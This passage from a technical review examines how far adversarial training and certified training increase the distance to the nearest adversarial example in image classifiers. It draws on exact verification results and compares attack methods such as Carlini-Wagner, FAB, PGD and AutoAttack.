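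The attack alone would have given almost the same gain, 4.3, because its error, measured as a ratio of averages, rose only slightly. Carlini and colleagues also calculated the percentage gap between the attack distance and the exact distance for each pair, then averaged those gaps, which gives 12.3% before the defence and 11.2% after. By that measure the attack was slightly more accurate on the defended network, so whether its error rose or fell depends on the averaging method.

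Attack error could account for the whole gain only if it were about 4.6 on the defended network, meaning that the attack missed adversarial examples more than four times closer than the ones it found. The exact distances rule this out for the 35 pairs.

Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, which reduces the average distance. By a rough calculation, accuracy would have to fall from 97% to about 23% to cancel the gain, if the 35 pairs were typical of correctly classified images. In Mądry and colleagues' larger MNIST network, accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%.

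### The pairs that Reluplex did not solve

The result's main weakness is that it covers 35 of the 90 pairs. The published counts for the L-infinity searches determine how the other 55 divide up.

| | Solved on the defended network | Timed out on the defended network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved on the undefended network | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Timed out on the undefended network | 46 | 6 | 52 |
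| Total | 81 | 9 | 90 |

Whether a pair entered the comparison therefore depended almost entirely on whether Reluplex could solve it on the undefended network. The pairs it solved there had unusually short attack distances, averaging 0.042, compared with 0.063 for all 90. The 52 that timed out must then have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the average for the solved pairs.

Choosing pairs that start out close tends to inflate the ratio. A pair may be close on the undefended network because of a quirk that a second network may not have. The distance would then grow even if the defence did nothing for the average pair.

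Including the results of unfinished searches gives averages for all 90 pairs, and subtracting the 35 solved pairs gives averages for the other 55.

| Pairs | Average before | Average after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 solved on both networks | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |
| The other 55 | 0.075 | 0.227 | 3.0 |
| All 90 | 0.061 | 0.203 | 3.3 |

The factor of 3.3 is a better estimate for the full set than 4.2, but it is unproven because both averages include upper bounds from unfinished searches. The average before the defence is less certain, since it includes 52 of these bounds and the average after includes nine. Shorter true distances before the defence would make the gain larger than 3.3, and shorter ones after it would make the gain smaller.

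A weaker statement about all 90 pairs follows from the published numbers. The 35 exact distances on the defended network add up to about 5.78. Even if the other 55 distances were all zero, the average over 90 pairs would be 5.78/90, or 0.064. The average before the defence was at most 0.061. After allowing for rounding and the precision of the search, this proves that the average increased by at least 3%, as long as Reluplex made no mistakes. Adding the exact distances of the 46 pairs that Reluplex solved only on the defended network would raise that figure.

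So the average distance certainly rose over the full set, and it probably rose about threefold.

### An average over targets is not the nearest error

These figures are all averages of targeted distances, so they do not give the untargeted distance. The 35 solved pairs might include the closest target for each of the ten images, or they might leave some images out. Each image has nine targets, so the 35 pairs could come from as few as four images.

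The averages imply an upper bound on the defended network's robustness to untargeted attacks. With an average distance of at most 0.203 over 90 pairs, no more than 61 pairs can have a distance of 0.3 or greater, so at least 29 have a known adversarial example within 0.3. Each image has nine pairs, so those 29 pairs must involve at least four of the ten images. Robust accuracy on these ten images at ε = 0.3 is therefore at most 60%.

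Mądry and colleagues' larger network classified 89.3% of test images correctly under their strongest attack at a limit of 0.3. Ten images are too few for a close comparison with that figure, which is only an upper bound because a stronger attack might find more errors. Still, if Carlini and colleagues trained with the same limit, the small network's training left many errors within the range it was supposed to protect, even though it multiplied the distance to the nearest adversarial example by four.

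### Seven pairs got worse

In 7 of the 35 pairs, the adversarial example was closer on the defended network than on the undefended one, by 12.8% on average. If these seven pairs started at about the average distance, the average distance for the other 28 must have grown by a factor of about five to produce the overall factor of 4.2.

If any of these seven targets is the closest wrong label for its image, the defence made that image easier to attack. This could have happened to between zero and seven of the ten images.

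Carlini and colleagues took the seven cases as a reason to test defences on many inputs. They did not settle how to choose a set that represents a network's behaviour well. Their own set is effectively smaller than its number of pairs, because pairs that share an image are not independent. They noticed that a poor attack result for one target label often came with poor results for the same image's other targets.

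### Why there is no L1 result

In the L1 norm, Reluplex solved 64 of 90 pairs on the defended network but only 6 on the undefended one. This left at most six pairs to compare, so Carlini and colleagues dropped the L1 experiments from their evaluation of the defence.

The training attack used an L-infinity limit, so the study tested the defence only in the norm it was built for. A defence can double the L-infinity distance without changing the L1 distance, as in the two-pixel example. The 2017 experiment does not show whether adversarial training on MNIST has a similar effect.

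### Why was the defended network easier to verify?

Carlini and colleagues had expected searches to take longer on the defended network, because a search that starts from a larger distance needs more queries. At the average attack distances, a search needs eight queries on the defended network and six on the undefended one. Yet Reluplex finished more than twice as many L-infinity searches on the defended network.

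They tested one explanation, that adversarial training produces a network whose ReLUs switch on and off less. For each original image and its adversarial example, they counted the ReLUs that were on for one and off for the other. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks.

That test compared only two images per pair, but a verifier has to cover every image within the permitted distance. A unit that is on for both images may be off for another image within that distance, so the count doesn't rule out a difference in the number of unstable units.

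Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, offer a different explanation, that adversarial training sets more weights to zero or close to it. The reasoning is simplest for a network without ReLUs. The rule for flat boundaries divides by the sum of the absolute weights to get an L-infinity distance, so training against the worst change penalises that sum. Statisticians have long used the same penalty, called L1 regularisation, to push many weights to zero. Fewer non-zero weights make the solver's linear problems smaller.

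Xiao and colleagues also found many sparse layers in adversarially trained networks with ReLUs. But this sparsity was not enough to make larger networks easy to verify. With an hour per image, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues proved robustness at ε = 0.1 for only 19% of images on an adversarially trained MNIST network. When Xiao and colleagues added an explicit L1 penalty during training, the share rose to 82% with two minutes per image. Setting the smallest weights to zero as well raised it to 89%.

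They did not examine the networks from the 2017 study, so sparsity is a plausible but unconfirmed reason for the difference between 38 and 81 solved pairs. The difference helped the study whatever its cause, because the lower bounds were needed for the defended network.

### From a small network to a large one

The proof covers two networks and ten images. Carlini and colleagues trained one network with the defence and one without, so the experiment can't separate the defence's effect from ordinary variation between training runs. They acknowledge that their results hold only for the networks and inputs they tested, but say they hope to give some intuition about how well the defence works.

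They also argue that small networks are useful for testing because a defence that fails on a small network will probably fail on a large one. If so, an exact test on a small network could identify bad defences before anyone spends effort attacking them on large networks.

Adversarial training is an awkward case for this argument. Mądry and colleagues trained a series of MNIST networks on PGD examples with a limit of 0.3, starting with one that had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubling the size. The small networks ended up giving every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. Someone who had tested the defence only on the smallest network would have rejected it, but larger networks learned to classify the altered images increasingly well.

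The attack found images that the defended network in the 2017 study assigned to each of the target labels, so that network did not always give the same answer. But the earlier example shows that a small model can fail because it is too small, and a tester would need to check for this before blaming the defence.

A defence's success on a small model also doesn't predict success on a large one, even if its failure does predict failure. A larger network has more ways to fit the attack used in training, and it may have adversarial examples that the attack misses. Carlini and colleagues' evidence that this did not happen comes from a network with 24 units per layer.

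A gain measured on MNIST's handwritten digits may also shrink or disappear on photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner caution against evaluating defences on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10. They attacked ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. On simple datasets, evading these methods required slightly larger changes than attacking an undefended network, but on more complex datasets the altered images still looked exactly like the originals.

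## Do the gains hold on other networks, datasets and training runs?

The 2017 proof covers one pair of small networks, ten images and targeted distances. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured untargeted distances on much larger networks, using 100 test images from each dataset. They ran a complete verifier at closely spaced values of ε, allowing an hour for each run. For each image, the largest ε at which the verifier proved that no adversarial example existed is a lower bound on the minimum L-infinity distance, and the smallest ε at which it found one is an upper bound.

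### Larger networks on MNIST

Bosman and colleagues started with twelve fully connected MNIST networks that verification researchers often use. They picked the one with the lowest median distance, which has 512 hidden units, and the one with the highest, which has about 3,000. They then trained each architecture adversarially in two ways, using FGSM with a limit of 0.2 and PGD with a limit of 0.3.

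On the larger network, the average certified distance rose from 0.073 to 0.223 with FGSM training and to 0.290 with PGD training. On the smaller one, it rose from 0.031 to 0.174 with FGSM training and to 0.268 with PGD training. The lower and upper bounds differed by only 0.002 to 0.003 on average, hardly more than the spacing of the values tested. PGD training multiplied the average distance by at least 3.8 on the larger network and 8.1 on the smaller one, calculated by dividing the lower bound after training by the upper bound before it.

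The defence probably accounts for only part of the eightfold gain in distance. The undefended small network classified only 75.7% of test images correctly, which is poor for MNIST. It came already trained from earlier work, whereas Bosman and colleagues trained the defended versions themselves and tuned the settings. FGSM training raised accuracy to 91.0%, so some of the gain in distance may come from better training in general.

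The gain also holds on images the networks were not trained on. After PGD training, the average distance was 0.270 on training images and 0.268 on test images for the smaller network, and 0.290 on both for the larger one.

However, the average is a poor guide to the most vulnerable images. On the larger network, the average certified distance roughly quadrupled after PGD training, but the lowest for any test image rose only from 0.005 to 0.007.

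PGD training also lowered the larger network's accuracy from 94.1% to 78.2%, while FGSM training raised it to 97.8%. The more robust version therefore depends on ε. Under a PGD attack with ε = 0.2, the FGSM-trained version classified 64.7% of images correctly and the PGD-trained version 68.0%. At ε = 0.3, the figures were 15.4% and 63.2%. Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, but the PGD-trained version appears to become the more accurate one somewhere below ε = 0.2.

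### Convolutional networks and traffic signs

Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurements on two convolutional MNIST networks and on two fully connected networks that classify German traffic signs. One convolutional network also had a version trained with DiffAI, a method that over-approximates what an attacker could achieve and includes the result in the loss.

In the table, each arrow points from the undefended network to the defended one, and the distances are averages over correctly classified test images. The smallest gain is the certified distance after the defence divided by the upper bound on the distance before it. The last column counts misclassified images as having a distance of zero.

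| Network | Training | Accuracy | Certified distance | Gap between bounds | Smallest gain | With errors as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 512 units | FGSM | 75.7% → 91.0% | 0.031 → 0.174 | 0.002 → 0.003 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| MNIST, 512 units | PGD | 75.7% → 80.2% | 0.031 → 0.268 | 0.002 → 0.003 | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| MNIST, 3,000 units | FGSM | 94.1% → 97.8% | 0.073 → 0.223 | 0.003 → 0.003 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
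| MNIST, 3,000 units | PGD | 94.1% → 78.2% | 0.073 → 0.290 | 0.003 → 0.003 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | PGD | 98.3% → 99.0% | 0.138 → 0.159 | 0.012 → 0.037 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | DiffAI | 98.3% → 97.7% | 0.138 → 0.149 | 0.012 → 0.006 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | PGD, limit 0.1 | 98.6% → 99.1% | 0.127 → 0.133 | 0.016 → 0.053 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional | PGD, limit 0.3 | 98.6% → 98.8% | 0.127 → 0.288 | 0.016 → 0.036 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
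| Traffic signs, 1,000 units | FGSM | 80.0% → 60.4% | 0.008 → 0.023 | 0.005 → 0.019 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Traffic signs, 1,000 units | PGD | 80.0% → 61.3% | 0.008 → 0.027 | 0.005 → 0.005 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Traffic signs, 6,000 units | FGSM | 79.4% → 58.6% | 0.007 → 0.014 | 0.010 → 0.028 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Traffic signs, 6,000 units | PGD | 79.4% → 67.3% | 0.007 → 0.015 | 0.010 → 0.029 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The average certified distance rose in every row, but that alone doesn't prove that the nearest adversarial examples are farther away. On the larger traffic-sign network, the average certified distance doubled but was still below 0.017, the average upper bound before the defence. The true average distance could therefore have changed by anything from a small loss to a sixfold gain.

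Among the convolutional networks, the clearest gain was in the medium one trained with a limit of 0.3, whose distance to the nearest adversarial example at least doubled with no loss of accuracy. With a limit of 0.1, the certified distance of the same architecture rose by only 5%, while the upper bound rose by 30%, from 0.143 to 0.186. Bosman and colleagues suspect that wide gaps between the bounds hide part of the improvement on some networks.

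(The published gap of 0.005 for the smaller PGD-trained traffic-sign network looks too small, because two-thirds of its images had at least one unresolved run between the bounds. The smallest gain doesn't depend on that number.)

### Where the verifier failed

Bosman and colleagues also trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 but excluded it from their main analysis because, for many images, no run of the verifier finished. This happened for 30% of correctly classified test images on the undefended version, 51% on the FGSM-trained version and 62% on the PGD-trained version.

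Excluding this network was sensible because the verifier left many images unsolved, and nothing suggests that the ones it solved are typical of the rest. Over the solved images, the average distance was 0.002 for the undefended version and 0.036 for the FGSM-trained one, an apparent gain of about 18 times. These averages cover 40 of the 57 images that the undefended version classified correctly, and 17 of 35 for the FGSM-trained version. The PGD-trained version, which had the most unsolved images, averaged only 0.006.

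Bosman and colleagues left out the convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, because between 19% and 60% of images were unsolved, and those for traffic signs, because the certified distances were generally zero. Their finding that adversarial training increases distances in almost all cases therefore rests mainly on MNIST and the smaller traffic-sign network.

### What happens to individual images

Bosman and colleagues compared whole distributions of distances and saw improvement from the least robust images to the most robust. This comparison is more informative than an average, but it doesn't show that every image improved.

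A defence can improve the whole distribution of distances while moving some images closer to their nearest adversarial examples. Suppose two images start at distances of 0.02 and 0.10, and a defence changes these to 0.16 and 0.05 respectively. The smaller of the two distances rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and the larger from 0.10 to 0.16, but the second image's distance has halved. In the 2017 experiment, 7 of 35 pairs moved closer in this way.

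Such reordering is likely, because the order of the images varies between networks even without a defence. Bosman and colleagues ranked test images by distance on each of the twelve ordinarily trained networks and computed the rank correlation for every pair. The average correlation was 0.39 and the lowest was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the order was the same on both networks.

To count the images that a defence made more vulnerable, a study has to compare each image's distance to its nearest adversarial example before and after the defence. An image has certainly become more vulnerable if the upper bound on this distance after the defence is below the lower bound before it.

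These averages also include only images that the network classifies correctly, and a defence can change which images those are. If a defended network misclassifies the images that used to be closest to the decision boundary, they drop out and the average rises, even if the distances for all other images stay the same. Counting each misclassified image as distance zero prevents this. On the larger fully connected MNIST network, this reduces the smallest gain for PGD training from 3.8 to 3.2, almost level with FGSM training at 3.0. On the smaller traffic-sign network, where accuracy fell by 19 points, it reduces the gain from 2.1 to 1.6.

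### Adversarial training made verification harder

In 2017, Reluplex finished more than twice as many searches on the adversarially trained network as on the undefended one. In contrast, Bosman and colleagues found more timeouts after adversarial training. On the smaller fully connected MNIST network, the number of timeouts rose from 3 to 209 with FGSM training and to 178 with PGD training. On the smaller traffic-sign network, it rose from 70 to about 600 with either method.

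Greater distances could explain the increase. The verifier has to work near the decision boundary, so when that boundary is further away, each run covers a larger set of images and leaves more ReLUs unstable. But distances also grew in the 2017 study, where verification became easier. The two studies used different verifiers and networks of very different sizes, so comparing them does not show which of these differences matters.

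The effect also varied in the 2025 study. For the larger fully connected MNIST network, PGD training raised the average computing time per image only from 5.0 to 5.7 hours. For the small convolutional network, the number of timeouts rose from 484 to 1,884 with PGD training but fell to 156 with DiffAI training. The DiffAI-trained network was the easiest to verify, and the bounds do not prove that its distance to the nearest adversarial example increased.

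Verification timeouts on a defended network reduce the network's certified distance, which lowers the smallest provable gain. A defence that makes verification harder may therefore look less effective than it is.

### Measuring networks too large for exact distances

When complete verification takes too long, researchers have to compare attack distances with certified distances from incomplete verifiers. Salman and colleagues did this on ten images from each dataset and found that the gap depended on the dataset and the training. On CIFAR-10, attack distances were 1.5 to 2 times the certified distances for every model. On MNIST, the ratio was up to 5 for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and below 1.5 for networks trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

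These factors determine how large a measured gain has to be before it proves anything:

smallest provable gain = measured gain / (attack distance after / certified distance after)

If attack distances on CIFAR-10 rise fourfold and the defended network has a gap factor of 2, the true gain is at least 2. If they rise by only 80%, the smallest provable gain is 0.9, so the defence may have achieved nothing. (The published factors are medians over a few images, so they are a guide to what a study can prove and no substitute for bounds on the images it uses.)

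Robust accuracy can give a firmer answer, because it requires verification at only one ε. Salman and colleagues ran Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier on the MNIST test set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. They tested each defended network at the ε used to train it.

| Training | ε | Error rate on unaltered images | Share with an error within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% to 94.04% |
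| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% to 34.37% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% |

These figures bound the median distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. On the ordinary network, more than half the images have an error within 0.05, so the median is at most 0.05. On the adversarially trained network, at least 65% have none within 0.1, so the median is above 0.1 and has at least doubled. For the network trained at 0.2 on a provable bound, the median is above 0.2, more than four times the ordinary network's, but it misclassifies nearly 16% of unaltered images.

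This evidence avoids several weaknesses of the 2017 experiment. It covers untargeted errors on a whole test set, and its ranges include unsolved images, which avoids the distortion that leaving them out could cause.

### Training for a certificate

Training on a provable bound is called certified training. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, passes the range of permitted pixel values through the network with interval arithmetic, then computes the loss for the worst combination of logits in the resulting ranges. This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so the optimiser cannot reduce it by making an attack fail, as it can in adversarial training.

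Pure interval training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so recent methods mix it with adversarial training. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but a verifier checks the finished network, and its proofs are valid however the network was trained.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced a method of this kind called AD-CERT. It trains a "student" network so that its probabilities on adversarial examples match those that an adversarially trained "teacher" gives to the unaltered images. The loss also includes an interval term. Both networks are seven-layer convolutional networks. The paper used the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN and AutoAttack, a standard test that runs several attacks. TinyImageNet is another set of small photographs.

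| Dataset | ε | Student, unaltered images | Student, certified | Student, under attack | Teacher, unaltered images | Teacher, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.55% | 99.47% | 98.97% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 94.64% | 99.43% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 68.39% | 88.67% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% | 73.55% | 41.99% |
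| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 31.14% | 46.78% | 33.16% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, which differ by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Uncertainty about the true value is no longer a serious problem for networks trained this way, even on photographs.

Melis and colleagues did not test an undefended network, but Bosman and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It classified 65.0% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.4% under a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.4%, while the AD-CERT network's is at least 35.8%. No stronger attack could reverse this difference. The two architectures differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the defence, but architecture alone probably does not explain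 a difference of 35 points.

The teachers are harder to judge. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack left the teacher with 42% accuracy, higher than the student's. But when Melis and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, it did not prove the teacher robust on any of them. The teacher may be more robust than the student, or stronger attacks may reduce its accuracy below the student's. A certified accuracy near zero leaves the success of adversarial training on this network unproven, but does not show that it failed.

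Certified accuracy can also fall while accuracy under attack rises. As Melis and colleagues reduced the weight of the interval term in the loss on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose both on unaltered images and under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply as the networks became too hard to verify.

### How much does the random seed matter?

All these comparisons use one network of each kind. Retraining a network with a different random seed, which affects choices such as the initial weights, will change the distances somewhat.

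Le and Cao trained ten four-layer residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. They used ordinary training and stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4%. The standard deviation of the networks' accuracies was 0.057 percentage points. They then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per proof.

| ε | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
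|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds corresponds to a difference in distance of only about 0.001, or 14% of 0.007, because certified accuracy falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 of distance in this range. Even that estimate may be a little high, because the curve for a single network is steeper than the average of ten curves. Some of the variation may also come from how easily the verifier handles each network.

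Le and Cao repeated the experiment on images of the surface of Mars, with networks that detect frost. The standard deviations were between 4.9 and 11.8 points. Converted in the same way, they are roughly 10% to 20% of the distance at five of the six values of ε, which is similar to MNIST, but about 40% at the smallest ε.

The choice of test images can also affect the result. Le and Cao split their images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so the differences in certified accuracy between seeds were real and not produced by the choice of images. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.31, so a seed may have looked good largely because of the images used. For average distances, 100 images seem to be enough. When Bosman and colleagues measured 400 more images on five of their networks,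 the averages changed by no more than 7%.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness. None gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points, less than the largest standard deviation Le and Cao measured on either of their datasets. This is a reason for caution, but Le and Cao tested ordinarily trained networks at values of ε where certified accuracy changes quickly, and networks with certified training may vary less. In the 2026 study, AD-CERT reached 35.84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in one comparison and 35.60% in another. The closest competing method with ReLUs scored 35.52%, so ranking the two methods requires repeated runs.

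### What one pair of networks can show

As a rough estimate, if the distances for the defended and undefended networks each vary by 14%, independently of each other, the ratio of defended to undefended distance varies by about 20%. Two standard deviations cover ratios from about 0.67 to 1.5. A single pair of networks could therefore show a ratio of up to about 1.5 even if the defence did nothing.

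This assumes that defended networks vary by the same proportion as ordinary ones, which Le and Cao did not test. If defended networks vary twice as much, the threshold rises to about 1.9.

By this standard, variation between seeds cannot explain the 4.2-fold increase reported in 2017, the more cautious threefold estimate for all the 2017 pairs, or the gains of three times or more on fully connected MNIST networks. A doubling, as on the medium convolutional network, is probably real, but a second pair would make it more convincing. The 1.6-fold gain on traffic signs, after counting errors as zero, is close to the threshold. A single pair is not enough to establish a gain of 10% or 30%, even if the distances are exact.

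Detecting smaller gains requires more networks. With ten of each kind, the uncertainty in the ratio falls from about 20% to 6%, and a gain of 15% would be distinguishable from the variation between seeds.

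## How close do attacks come to the true distance?

The exact distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot feasibly be computed for most networks in use, so a measured increase in that distance is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. How much an attack overestimates the distance depends partly on how it searches.

### Fixed limits and smallest changes

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, which keep the change to an image within a fixed limit ε, from minimum-norm attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, because the distance found for each image is the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on it.

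A tester can get a distance from a fixed-budget attack by running the same binary search as with a verifier, but when PGD finds no error, it may have missed one. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.09 and the search starts with an interval from 0 to 0.4. If PGD misses the error when searching within 0.2, the binary search continues between 0.2 and 0.4, so the final distance is more than twice the true one.

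Repeating the attack also takes time. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, ran PGD at five limits on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 random starts each. It took 31,900 seconds for L-infinity or L2 changes. Their own minimum-norm attack, with as many starts, took 12,093 seconds and covered every limit. (PGD could save some time by skipping images that already failed at a smaller limit.)

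### The constant in the Carlini-Wagner attack

In the Carlini-Wagner objective, the constant c multiplies a penalty equal to the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's. A larger c puts more weight on causing an error relative to keeping the distance small.

The undefended two-pixel network, with margin 0.5 − 2s, shows what c does. With the squared L2 distance, the attack minimises

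(change to pixel 1)² + (change to pixel 2)² + c·max(0.5 − 2s, 0)

The two pixels play the same role, so both change by the same amount, a. While the margin is positive, the sum is 2a² + c·(0.5 − 4a), which is lowest at a = c. With c = 0.05, the attack stops at a = 0.05, where the margin is still 0.3 and the network makes no error. With any c of 0.125 or more, it stops at a = 0.125, on the decision boundary, because the penalty is zero there and a larger change would only increase the distance.

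Since nobody knows the right c in advance, the attack searches for it. It raises c until a run produces an error, then does a binary search between the values that failed and those that worked, and keeps the closest error from any run. In the two-pixel example, every large c gives the exact answer. On a real network, a large c makes the penalty dominate from the first step, so the attack may end at an error that is easy to reach but far from the original input.

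The attack is slow because every value of c requires a complete minimisation. According to Cinà and colleagues, most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and run several times to find c.

### Projecting onto a linearised boundary

Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, approximates the decision boundary near the current image by a flat one. It repeats these steps:

1. Replace the difference between the correct logit and each wrong one with its linear approximation at the current image. This gives one flat boundary for each wrong class.
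2. Compute the distance to each of these boundaries with the rule for flat boundaries, and choose the nearest boundary.
3. Find the point on it that is closest to the current image and the point on it that is closest to the original image, allowing only valid pixel values.
4. Move to a weighted average of these two points, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the one closest to the original. Go slightly past the boundary, because the approximation is not exact.
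5. If the model misclassifies the new image, record its distance, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original.

At the end, FAB searches the straight line between the closest error and the original image for a still closer error.

The weighted average in step 4 pulls the search back towards the original image. Suppose the original is (0, 0), the current image is (0.3, 0.1), and the approximate boundary is the line where the two pixels add up to 0.5. The point on the boundary closest to the current image is (0.35, 0.15), at an L2 distance of 0.381 from the original. The point on the boundary closest to the original is (0.25, 0.25), at a distance of 0.354. With a weight of 0.1 on the second point, the attack moves to (0.34, 0.16), at a distance of 0.376. DeepFool, an older attack, would move to (0.35, 0.15) and stop if the model misclassified that point. FAB continues, and each round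 can bring it a little closer to the original.

Croce and Hein also point out that FAB has no step size to choose and that multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its path. PGD is sensitive to both the step size and the scale of the logits.

### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Some attacks use no gradients. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs only the label the model gives. It starts from an image that the model misclassifies, which can be very different from the original. It tries small random changes that bring this image closer to the original, and keeps those that leave it misclassified. The paper compared it with gradient-based attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

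Changing only the gradients does not affect an attack like this. The undefended two-pixel network and the flat one give identical labels, so the Boundary Attack follows the same path on both if it starts from the same image and uses the same random numbers. The measured gain is then 1, which is correct, whereas FGSM produced a gain of 8. But searching by random proposals is slow when an image has thousands of pixel values.

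### AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein put FAB into a standard test called AutoAttack, published in the same year. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe it as a fixed sequence of four attacks:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual training loss.
- APGD with a different loss, a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant.
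- FAB.
- Square, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It uses the model's scores but no gradients.

AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so the amount of computation it needs depends on the model. Scionis and colleagues count every forward or backward pass through the network as one query. On CIFAR-10 with L-infinity changes, AutoAttack used 192 queries per image on a model with 0% robust accuracy and 6,691 on one with 67.8%.

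An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, so adding an attack cannot make the estimate worse. How much it helps depends on whether the attacks miss different images. Two attacks that each miss 10% of the vulnerable images together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same ones.

Croce and Hein's tests show how much a single attack can overestimate robustness. They used six models for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with five limits on the size of the change for each, and compared every attack with the best result that any attack achieved. For L2 changes, PGD with 100 starts overestimated robust accuracy by up to 64.8 percentage points and Carlini-Wagner by up to 65.4, while FAB was never more than 1.6 points off. FAB did worse for L-infinity changes, where its largest overestimate was 17.1 points, compared with 10.7 for PGD. Running both attacks and keeping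 the lower figure would give an estimate at least as close to the best result as either attack alone.

### Carlini-Wagner against exact distances

The best attack in a group may still be far from the true distance, and only a verifier can show how far. In the 2017 study, the average gap between the Carlini-Wagner distance and the exact distance was about 12%. The average gap was also about 12% across all 81 L-infinity pairs that Reluplex solved on the defended network, where the attack distance averaged 0.211 and the exact distance averaged 0.193. In L1, the average gap on that network was about 6% across 64 pairs.

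Some individual errors are much larger than these averages. Carlini and colleagues found many cases where the exact distance was 30% or 40% lower than the attack distance, an attack error of about 1.4 to 1.7. The worst results they describe came from the image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, where the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. They do not say whether these are percentages of the attack distance or of the exact distance, so the largest attack error is either 1.89 or 1.47. If the attack error for the same image and target was a typical 1.08 before the defence, the measured gain in distance would be at least a third too high.

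Gradient descent caused these errors. For most target labels, its first steps led away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a more distant one, where it stopped because no small change improved the result. When Carlini and colleagues moved the image slightly towards the nearest adversarial example before starting, gradient descent found that example. Moving the image slightly in a random direction did not help much. This suggests that more random starts would not have fixed the problem, since there are far more wrong directions than right ones in a 784-pixel image.

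Taking the closest result over all nine target labels doesn't reliably fix it either, since poor results tended to cluster on the same images.

### Where PGD misses errors

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact error rates on MNIST. The table shows the five networks for which their verifier resolved every test image. One was trained adversarially, and the other four, which share an architecture, were trained on a provable bound for the limit shown. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images for which PGD found no error, excluding images that the network misclassifies without any change.

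| Training | ε | Error rate under PGD | Exact error rate | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| Provable bound | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Provable bound | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Provable bound | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Provable bound | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD would give a robust accuracy of 60.8%, when the true figure is 51.0%. The size of the error varies between networks and is largest for the one trained to resist large changes, so comparisons based on PGD can be biased towards some defences.

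Tjeng and colleagues then sorted the images by their exact minimum distance and ran PGD once on each, from a random starting point. PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, but its success rate dropped sharply as the minimum distance approached ε.

They attribute this to PGD's starting point. PGD succeeds only if it starts in a basin of attraction, a region from which the gradient leads to an error. When the minimum distance is far below ε, errors usually fill much of the permitted space, so many starting points lead to one. The errors may occupy only a small region at the edge if the minimum distance is just below ε.

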